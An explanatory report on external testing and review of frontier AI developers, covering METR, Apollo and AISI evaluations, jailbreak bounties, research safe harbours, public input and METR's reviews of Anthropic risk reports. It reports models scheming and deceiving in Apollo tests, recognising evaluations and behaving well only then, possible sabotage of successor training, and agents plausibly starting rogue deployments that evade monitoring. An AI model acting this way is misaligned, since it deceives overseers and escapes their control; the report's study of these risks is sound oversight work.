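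METR set out to assess the claims that using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and that AI had already dramatically accelerated research there while the company was developing the model. The second claim is about the company, so nobody could settle it by prompting a model for two weeks.

METR called the evaluation preliminary. It said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies and that the summary did not assess the model's alignment.

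Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that the model is far from able to substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers, and that internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. These are the two tests in the research threshold of Anthropic's policy. The card also says that external testing produced findings "consistent with this determination".

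That wording is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily think outsiders had confirmed the result, although METR had expressly declined to verify any threshold. Anthropic could have prevented this misunderstanding by repeating METR's caveat in the same paragraph.

METR used little information from Anthropic when it tested Mythos 5 in June but relied on the company much more for the next two Mythos models.

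| Model and date of summary | What METR worked from | METR's view of the evidence or result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, 9 June 2026 | 38 of its hardest software tasks, an open-ended research task and a little information from Anthropic | Probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire, an interview and a few tests over 10 business days | The company's information was a primary source, and METR's own tests complemented it |
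| Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November 2026 | API access to an early version, a questionnaire and a researcher interview | Substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to fully automate AI research |

Part of the reason is that METR is running out of hard tests. It could not find an upper limit to Mythos 5's abilities with its tasks, including some that no public model it had tested had solved before (METR, 2026). For Mythos 5.1, it relied on what Anthropic told it (METR, 2026). This is sensible, because a company that uses a model every day knows things about it that an outside evaluator cannot discover in two weeks. But it means that METR is increasingly giving an expert opinion on the developer's evidence, while most readers will probably assume it measured the model independently.

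### Complaints about time

Outside testers have had from less than a week to more than 20 business days to test a model before its release. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model, fix faulty tests and rerun them.

After testing Mythos 5, METR said that a better and more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, says that Apollo, METR and CAISI all lack the time and access they need for rigorous testing.

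The best-known complaint, reported by the Financial Times in April 2025, is that OpenAI gave its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, rather than the months they had been given before. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation can save time on a fixed set of tests. It helps less when a tester notices something strange and wants to investigate, as CAISI's team did with the flaws in ChatGPT Agent that at first looked useless. Testers facing a deadline are likely to cut this kind of investigation first.

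However, even with another month of access to GPT-5.6 Sol, METR would still have had too few long tasks that the model could not cheat on. METR can build better tasks between releases, without access to any developer's model, if it has the staff. In September 2026 it had little spare capacity. Between the 1st and the 23rd, it published summaries on two Anthropic models and recorded its observations on a third.

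### When a tester advises against release

In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it publicly or internally. When deception would help it reach its goal, that version schemed and deceived at rates Apollo considered too high.

Anthropic published this advice in its model report in May 2025. It said it had since largely fixed the underlying fault that made the early version too willing to follow harmful instructions, and it released a later version. Apollo's advice was about the early version, so Anthropic didn't overrule it by releasing the later one. Apollo's tests used extreme scenarios, and some of the model's schemes would probably have failed in practice.

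The case is still the clearest example of a private tester giving a developer advice it would not have wanted. Apollo could not have stopped the release, and the public learned of the advice because Anthropic chose to publish it. Apollo tested an early version, so Anthropic could act on the result without cancelling a launch.

### The objection to testing only the finished model

METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made the general argument for earlier testing. It argued that tests before release are not an adequate framework for managing AI's risks, because a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and during that time thieves could steal it or staff could misuse it. A test in the last two weeks before release comes too late to prevent theft or misuse in those months.

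An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, has since strengthened the argument. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the incident and says that testing a final version could not have caught it because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Apollo argues that such tests are insufficient. One reason is that a misaligned model could start running copies of itself without permission inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor, long before release. Apollo also argues that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An outsider who has only the model can't see whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff use the model, or what happens after an alarm.

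The remaining reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. Apollo Research (2026) explained in May that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests might behave well during testing and differently afterwards. METR saw some evaluation awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about METR's test environment.

Only the point about internal use is strictly about timing. A tester could arrive six months earlier and still know nothing about the company's monitoring, and an early version of the model might also detect that it was being tested. Apollo wants deeper as well as earlier access, including to the model's internal workings.

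Developers are reluctant to show outsiders how they train their models. Apollo Research suggests that an independent assessor could examine the sensitive material and report only the conclusion. Assessors who specialise in AI scheming could also use what they learn at one developer when reviewing the next. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could ever learn, and that sharing expertise this way works only if such reviews become normal across the industry.

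AISI, the British institute, describes a less demanding option, which is to test a model whenever it surpasses the previous state of the art during training, and again after major updates or when outside advances might give it new abilities. Another is to assess a whole company at regular intervals, which METR now prefers. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) calls this much more promising for judging the risks of misalignment than examining one model at release.

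Late tests are still useful. Many misuse risks begin at public release, because a criminal who wants help with a pathogen usually cannot get access to a model that only the developer's staff can use. The final safeguards may also not exist until the last few weeks before release. UK AISI had too little opportunity to test GPT-5.5's final safeguards, and an assessor who had visited only during training would have missed them entirely. Late testing by SecureBio led OpenAI to strengthen the safeguards on one version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

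The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading developers founded, says outside assessors can offer developers independent methods, specialist knowledge and a fresh view. It considers them particularly valuable when a model approaches a dangerous threshold or when a developer is trying a new safeguard. They can also help in classified fields, where the developer may lack the data to test its own model.

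## The part played by academics, civil society and the public

Paragraph VIII names academics, civil society and the public alongside governments. Signatories have explained at some length how they consult these groups on how a model should behave, but much less about any part the groups play in judging whether a model is too dangerous to release. Academics come closest to playing such a part, though many study models without being invited to.

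### Academics as hired experts

Universities rarely appear among the organisations that test models before release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares nine developers, seven of them Seoul signatories, and mostly lists companies, non-profits and government institutes as outside testers. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, told the institute that it had commissioned no such testing. This answer reflects poorly on the company but is acceptable under paragraph VIII of the commitments.

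Individual scientists more often take part in uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task when a model helps them. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked experts with PhDs to work out a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. In a randomised trial, Panoplia Laboratories had novices attempt laboratory work with help from models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a control group had only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated and partly funded that trial.

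These trials are probably better evidence of biological risk than exam scores, because they test what people can actually do. But they are slow, and developers don't run one for every model. The institute found none for Opus 4.7, and OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised one since GPT-5. The experts who take part are mostly subjects of the experiment. They help to produce a measurement, as did the seven academics who gave OpenAI unpublished results for its biology test, but the company interprets it.

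Academics would be well suited to checking those decisions. The institute looked for any mention of independent experts commissioned by developers to verify their dangerous-capability tests and their interpretation of the results, and found none for the nine models it examined.

### Research without permission

Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a chatbot that refuses to explain nerve agents in English will explain them in Zulu. She has to ask it, and asking breaks the company's usage policy. The company can then close her account, which may also end her other research, and in principle it can sue her.

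In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported from their own experience that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image company Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. In the United States, a company might also sue researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law against getting round technical locks. The paper's examples of legal trouble come mainly from older kinds of security research, but OpenAI, in trying to get a New York Times lawsuit dismissed, alleged that the newspaper had hacked its model.

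Longpre and colleagues withheld most details of the suspensions to protect the researchers, so it is hard to know how common they were. They also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. Even so, researchers can be deterred without being punished, and the team's colleagues described choosing milder topics or sharing findings only with close contacts. Many preferred Meta's Llama models, which they could download and attack on their own machines.

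Some companies run research access programmes, which may offer free credits or deeper access to a model. The company chooses who gets in, and often doesn't notify rejected applicants. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get in.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that AI companies make two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules, which usually means reporting a flaw promptly and keeping the details private for about 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any it had suspended wrongly. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers, as the University of Michigan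 has done for access to Meta's social media data.

Criminals might pose as researchers. This is not a serious problem for the legal promise, because a court can look afterwards at what the person did with the findings. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company has to decide whether to block an account before it knows how the findings will be used, and a student's questions may look just like a terrorist's. Vetting by universities would help students but not talented hackers with no affiliation.

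### What signatories have adopted

Six of the seven developers that Longpre and colleagues compared later signed the Seoul commitments. In early 2024 only Cohere got full marks for a legal safe harbour, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got partial marks. OpenAI had extended its protection to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the paper, a rare case of a signatory changing a policy because academics asked. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting safe harbours. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) concluded that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection.

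In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for other organisations, published a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to waive some of their terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party sues them. HackerOne named no adopters at launch.

Anthropic is one of its customers but does not seem to have adopted the new standard by May. Anthropic's bounty policy from that month leaves the AI safe harbour entry blank. The policy protects people who look for faults in the company's code and infrastructure if they act in good faith "in our sole determination", the kind of wording Longpre and colleagues had objected to two years earlier. The programme does not cover jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards.

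In 2025, Longpre and other researchers proposed standard forms for reporting AI flaws, company infrastructure for outsiders who disclose them, and a way for developers to share information about flaws with each other, according to MIT News. Sharing matters because an attack that works on one company's model will often work on another's.

A demonstration version, FLARE-AI, followed in July 2026 and was introduced in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). It turns one form into a report for every affected developer, security body and incident database. The project drew on 49 experts from 32 organisations. Its team consulted Anthropic and Google, but this did not commit either company to reading the reports. At launch, the system could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

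### Bug bounties

Bounties pay outsiders for finding faults, and a few directly address severe risks. In one Anthropic challenge, 339 people had more than 300,000 chats with a protected model, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many harmful requests.

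Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced another round, on filters the company was developing to meet a stricter standard in its safety framework. Outsiders were therefore testing filters the company needed to comply with its own rules, which is a more substantial role than most signatories give anyone outside the professional testing firms.

| Programme in summer 2026 | Who can take part | Highest reward | Publication |
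|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological risks | Applicants it accepts | $50,000 | Covered by a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, mainly biological risks | Applicants it accepts or invites | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Allowed once the timing is agreed |

OpenAI doubled its biological bounty reward in July and made the programme permanent (OpenAI, 2026). Its separate public bounty, launched in March, covers problems such as attackers hijacking a user's AI agent, but excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted six rewards from OpenAI's public programme and reported a recent average payment of $250, the minimum. The post suggested that robust products were the most likely explanation, but outsiders cannot check this because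 OpenAI does not publish the reports it rejects.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google, Meta and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. xAI gives an email address for such problems, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply after writing to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon.

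Google argues that addressing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, which a bounty is badly suited to reward. It directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found no way to describe the method of an attack. Even if Google is right about bounties, it could still provide a reporting form and have someone read the submissions.

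Some secrecy in these programmes is justified, because a criminal can copy a working jailbreak if a researcher publishes it before the company has fixed it. But Anthropic's main bounty forbids participants to discuss even fixed faults without the company's consent. Once a fault is fixed, the ban benefits Anthropic's reputation more than the public, and it may stop a researcher from warning another company with the same weakness.

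Anthropic's cyber programme allows researchers both to publish and to warn other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference from its rules on biological jailbreaks to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the American government's action against Fable 5 in June. That seems plausible, because it is hard to see why researchers should have to stay silent permanently about a fixed biological jailbreak but not a fixed cyber one.

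### Civil society, mostly uninvited

Civil society groups have had more influence as critics than as advisers. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* reported that campaigners and trade unions were concerned that the AI summits had excluded workers and others. An advisory council could give such groups a regular role. The safety frameworks mostly refer to unnamed "external experts", so readers can't tell whether these have ever included a charity or a union.

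In 2026 Anthropic invited comments from academia, industry, civil society and government on a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The scale concerns a severe risk, and sharing one could affect how urgently companies respond to an attack. But Anthropic had already drafted it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and asked everyone else to comment by email. Outsiders cannot see who commented or which changes, if any, resulted from the comments.

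The Future of Life Institute learns more by questioning developers directly. In April 2026, it sent nine developers 35 questions for its AI Safety Index, including some about their financial and governance ties to outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Mistral did not, and xAI failed to reply for the first time since the index began. Seven independent experts graded the companies on their answers and public documents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment.

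The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and must assume that official reports are truthful. It can embarrass a company with a poor grade, but it has no right to see the records behind the company's answers. PauseAI was in the same position when it complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Public input on a model's values

The largest exercises involving the public concern how models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, with roughly a third of the participants in the United States. OpenAI showed each person 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, with four answers to each, and asked them to rank the answers and explain their rankings.

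OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It also published the data, so other researchers can look for conclusions that the company missed.

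The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it sounds. OpenAI chose the prompts, and participants never read the rules or saw the final proposals. OpenAI used an AI model's interpretation of the rules in place of the rules themselves, and notes that a different model might have interpreted them differently. The company also says that public input is less likely to change its more fundamental rules.

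Anthropic had earlier asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how researchers went further than a survey by training a model on the public's principles and comparing it with a baseline model. The public's version showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the question positively where the baseline refused.

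Neither exercise asked people how much risk of catastrophe they would accept. Some of the principles may affect how a model handles dangerous requests, but that is different from deciding whether a company should release the model.

No signatory appears to explain a role for the public in that decision. SaferAI looked for one in the twelve frameworks it scored and found almost nothing. The bounties don't provide one, since participants try to break a safeguard and the company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A signatory may have added a public role since SaferAI scored its framework, but under its much-revised policy of July 2026, Anthropic still consults experts and reviewers rather than the public.

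### Should the public help to judge severe risks?

The case for involving the public is that people who might die in an epidemic should have some say in how much a company may raise the risk of one. Experts can estimate the chance of harm, but their training doesn't qualify them to decide how much risk other people should bear in return for better software. A company's executives are also poorly placed to decide, because they get much of the benefit but bear only a small share of the risk.

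A common objection to consulting the public is that people lack the expertise. OpenAI found that its survey had not led people to consider wider dangers, such as mass political persuasion, and wanted more deliberation and expert advice before making consequential changes. People's views can also change often, even from day to day, as many teams found in an earlier OpenAI grant programme for methods of gathering public input.

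These are good reasons not to settle a threshold with a quick poll, but they are weaker objections to a panel that hears evidence for several days, as a jury does. Suppose experts told such a panel that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of a deadly outbreak from 10 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000, and might also speed up the search for new medicines. The panel could judge whether the possible benefit was worth the added risk without knowing any virology, and it might even accept more risk than the company would.

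Secrecy and hazardous information are also less of an obstacle for a panel than for testing. A panel would need to know roughly what a model could help someone do, how likely the experts thought that was and how much they disagreed. It would not need the recipe for a pathogen or the company's training methods. A tester trying to break a safeguard may need detail that is much more dangerous, and companies already give that to strangers they accept into bounty programmes.

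Deciding who sits on the panel would be harder. The risk falls on people in every country, including many countries with no frontier developer and no representation at the summits. OpenAI's survey was unusually broad, but participants still had to read English.

The experts would also struggle to supply the figures. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, for example, gives no probability of harm. Until developers estimate that probability, even roughly, a panel could say how much risk it would tolerate but not whether a particular model exceeded that level.

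## Outside review of risk reports and of compliance with frameworks

In its risk reports, Anthropic rates the danger from its models in words such as "very low" rather than in numbers. METR has reviewed several of these reports since 2025. The reviews address questions that testing a model cannot settle, including whether a company has set its danger threshold at the right level. Outsiders have done much less to check whether companies follow their own frameworks, which is a separate task.

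A tester measures what a model does, while a reviewer judges the developer's argument about it. Suppose a developer writes that its model poses little threat to hospitals because it failed nine of ten hacking tasks. Even if a tester reran the tasks and got the same score, a reviewer could object that an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

The reviewer starts with an unredacted draft of the risk report, often accompanied by unpublished internal documents. It identifies the claims on which the report's conclusion depends, asks the developer for the evidence behind them, and sends back objections. The developer can answer these or correct the report. The reviewer then publishes a verdict. If it has seen both the redacted and unredacted versions, it can also tell readers whether the redactions hide anything important.

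METR judges the evidence, the reasoning and the truth of each major claim separately, because a claim may be true even if the developer argued for it badly. It calls an objection "critical" only if the problem makes METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion.

### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic uses AI research as an early proxy for other fields because it understands AI research best. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of its own entry-level researchers, and so was unlikely to automate research in other fields.

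Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

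Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and later wrote that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its risk report, the company stated that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

That was inaccurate. Anthropic disclosed in correspondence with METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The company said this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but Anthropic had still counted a missing answer as a negative one. According to METR, 15 people actually put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

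METR found more serious faults in the survey than the one answer in 16, which would hardly matter if the survey were otherwise strong. An employee who saw a 1% chance of the model replacing a junior colleague within three months would have ticked the same box as one who saw a 45% chance. Anthropic could have summarised the result in the same way even if all 16 employees had thought the odds were nearly even.

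METR also thought the wording might nudge staff towards low answers. Anthropic told staff in the opening line that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher safety level in the company's framework. The label on the table containing the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic then followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but it had read only summaries of the exchanges. METR also doubted that people could judge AI's effects on productivity accurately, based on its own trials with programmers.

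METR had two objections that a better survey would not have resolved. First, Anthropic had assumed that models would automate AI research before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it explicitly. Second, Anthropic had treated full automation as the threshold for danger. METR objected that AI could advance much faster without full automation if models ran every experiment and analysed every result while people still chose the direction of research.

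The second objection is the closest METR came in this review to judging whether a framework is adequate. METR said it was "uncertain" whether ruling out full automation was enough to consider the risk low. The research threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy also counts a doubling in the speed of AI progress, which covers much of the gap METR described.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but concluded that the evidence in the risk report was inadequate. In the summary of its original review, METR says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on that evidence alone. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 supported Anthropic's conclusion, as did further information from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes. After months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was substantially automating any field relevant to the risk.

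The verdict seems right, but it relies partly on the model's record of public use, which a reviewer working before release would not have had. By the time METR finished, Anthropic also had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the argument nor the review covered.

### How Anthropic's text was to change

METR began the review on 6 March and sent Anthropic a list of objections on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two finished reviews. One assessed the risk report as it stood, and the other assumed two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. The first correction would clarify that one respondent had never directly answered the key question. The second would add the word "modest" to the description of the improvements mentioned in the survey, because its omission slightly overstated the result.

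In response, METR removed one significant and one minor objection from the updated review. It kept four significant and three minor ones because the corrections would make Anthropic's account of the survey accurate but would not improve the survey itself. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". It also suggested that Anthropic track earlier signs of acceleration, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency.

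Anthropic had the right to veto the review but did not request any redactions. It also let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, which is a useful safeguard because people would have known to ask why if the review had never appeared.

### The other reviews of Anthropic's reports

The series began in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning its successor's training data. The report described the exercise as practice for possible future duties under the company's policy. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR.

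For this first review, METR had just under ten weeks and unusually good means of checking what Anthropic told it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that METR asked the company to complete an assurance checklist, like the one OpenAI had completed for GPT-5. METR then got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. It managed only one interview and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview provides little evidence, but the method is promising because a company that gave a false answer would risk being contradicted by its own staff.

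The checklist also led to the best example of a reviewer correcting a developer. It included a question about training pressure on the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. Anthropic at first told METR that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This looks like an honest mistake, since Anthropic found the evidence itself, but it might have gone unnoticed if nobody outside the company had asked.

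METR had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Those estimates mattered to the argument that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessors, and Anthropic redacted them from the public report. METR thought the redaction was appropriate but recommended that Anthropic tell readers what kind of information it had removed. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had shared such an estimate with METR.

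METR compared the redacted and unredacted reports in full. It found that the cuts were small, that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, and that protecting commercial secrets and preventing misuse justified them on balance. A reader with only the redacted report could see the marks but could not confirm that every cut was marked, small and justified.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. It was mainly concerned that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals almost by instinct, without reasoning about them in writing, so that Anthropic's tests would miss them. METR thought this was unlikely and would not pose a significant risk in a model this limited.

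An earlier draft of the review contained 6 significant and 17 minor objections. Anthropic dealt with many of them by revising its report, and the published review has 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Readers got a better report, but they could no longer see much of what had been wrong with it.

METR handled this better in March 2026, when it published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, the 11 February text and a revision it received on 3 March. METR advised readers to use the review of the earlier version, and it gave the same advice for the two reviews in May. Anthropic still gets credit for its corrections, but they no longer hide the faults in the original report.

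For the March review, METR read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Its main doubt was about Anthropic's tests for harmful tendencies (the alignment assessment), because Opus 4.6 might have recognised the tests and behaved well for that reason. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. Here too, METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

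This sort of reassurance will not always be available. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Mythos 5 and a model called only "Model 2", which Anthropic had apparently not released. An unreleased model has no record of public use for outsiders to learn from, so a reviewer depends almost entirely on the company's evidence. Anthropic also had Claude review its misalignment assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and hardly counts as an outside reviewer.

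The outside review of that assessment came on 20 October and was less thorough than the earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called it "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic made no redactions. After the company reviewed the text and commented, METR made minor changes to wording and method but did not change any of its conclusions.

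Anthropic again had the right to veto publication. This is hard to reconcile with its July policy, which gives outside reviewers of risk reports the freedom to publish. Perhaps the company thought this freedom applied only to reviews the policy formally requires. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future, and METR's next review, on 5 November, was done under a new arrangement with much more access.

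Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have given the August review a stronger basis by requesting it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so when the report came out. He thought it should at least request a review next time.

METR's reviews also leave out some of the most serious risks. METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and it says it lacks expertise in those fields and in cybersecurity. Anthropic has since named SecureBio among its evaluators (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), so the gap on biological risks may shrink.

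### The Frontier Risk Report

In all these reviews, METR responded to a case that Anthropic had written. In early 2026, METR also ran a pilot in which it did the whole assessment itself, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concerns the AI agents that these companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw written reasoning. Each company also shared private information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast its AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. Because METR was assessing companies rather than particular models, it could repeat the exercise at regular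 intervals without waiting for a model release.

METR examined whether agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It considered what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might attempt them and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. It drew on its own tests, published research, information from the companies and an exercise in which a METR researcher had attacked Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company.

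In a report that depended on the companies' cooperation, METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against a company's efforts to find and stop them. METR expected the agents to become substantially better at this within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

The four companies had no right to approve the public report. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on arrangements that had required it to submit evaluations for approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

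But any company could leave the pilot silently before it had approved the release of its private information. Readers therefore can't tell whether any company besides the four that stayed had joined, disliked its private report and left. If one did, the published findings may have left out the worst case.

The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says that companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not note each removal. Readers therefore have less evidence for some of the conclusions than METR had.

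METR says it accepted such terms because it needs good working relationships with the companies. This need influenced its decision to offer the silent exit and made it slower to object to redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. One commenter on the post thought the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation.

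Leaving out a claim that METR could not defend is good practice. Avoiding comparisons between the companies does more harm, because a finding about all four together makes it hard to hold any one of them accountable. A member of parliament who wanted to question the company with the weakest monitoring could not identify it from the report. On the other hand, the four competitors might never have shown their internal models to the same assessor without some protection from embarrassing comparisons. METR stands by its conclusions but says it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

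### Checking whether developers follow their frameworks

METR only touched on compliance with frameworks in its reviews of the risk reports. In 2025 it asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the sabotage report or the work behind it. The company replied that it had received no reports of sabotage-related breaches of its policy. This is mildly reassuring only if employees who knew of a breach would have reported it.

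A compliance review would look for breaches directly. If a framework required biology tests before every major release, a reviewer could choose three releases, ask for the test logs, compare their dates with the release dates, and interview the person who approved each result. The reviewer would not need to decide whether biology tests were the right precaution. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, published in May 2025, sets out how such reviews might work. Its contributors include people from universities, METR and SaferAI.

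Staff would probably follow the rules more carefully if they expected a review, as research on audits in other industries suggests. They might also tell an outside reviewer about problems they had kept from senior managers. Boards would get information from someone other than the managers they supervise. Competitors would benefit too, because some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what their rivals have released. If one company could see that another was keeping its safety promises, it might feel less pressure to relax its own safety measures.

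The most obvious danger is a leak. A reviewer may learn how a company protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and anyone who stole the reviewer's notes could use them to plan a theft of the weights. The paper cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020, though third parties include many suppliers besides reviewers. A company can reduce the danger by vetting reviewers, logging which files they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. A good reviewer may also find security faults that the company has missed.

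Reviews also take money and managers' time. Some of that money and time is needed however narrow the review is, so the burden is heavier for small developers. Employees might write less frankly if they knew an outsider would read what they wrote. A reviewer who wrongly passed a company could leave the public worse informed than no review would have.

Compliance reviews could also encourage companies to promise less. In finance or aviation, a reviewer often checks a company against rules that someone else wrote, but a frontier developer writes its own framework and can rewrite it. A reviewer could never find a company in breach of a promise that it "may" consult outsiders. Outside review of compliance is therefore much more useful if someone also reviews whether the framework is adequate.

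A partial remedy is for the company and the reviewer to turn the framework into a list of specific controls before the review begins. They would have to agree, for instance, on how often counts as "usually". Creating this list is one of six design choices that *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* combines into three suggested approaches.

| Design choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
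|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | Accounting firm and evaluation firm | Accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Internal procedures and staff interviews as well | Evidence of daily practice and technical systems as well |
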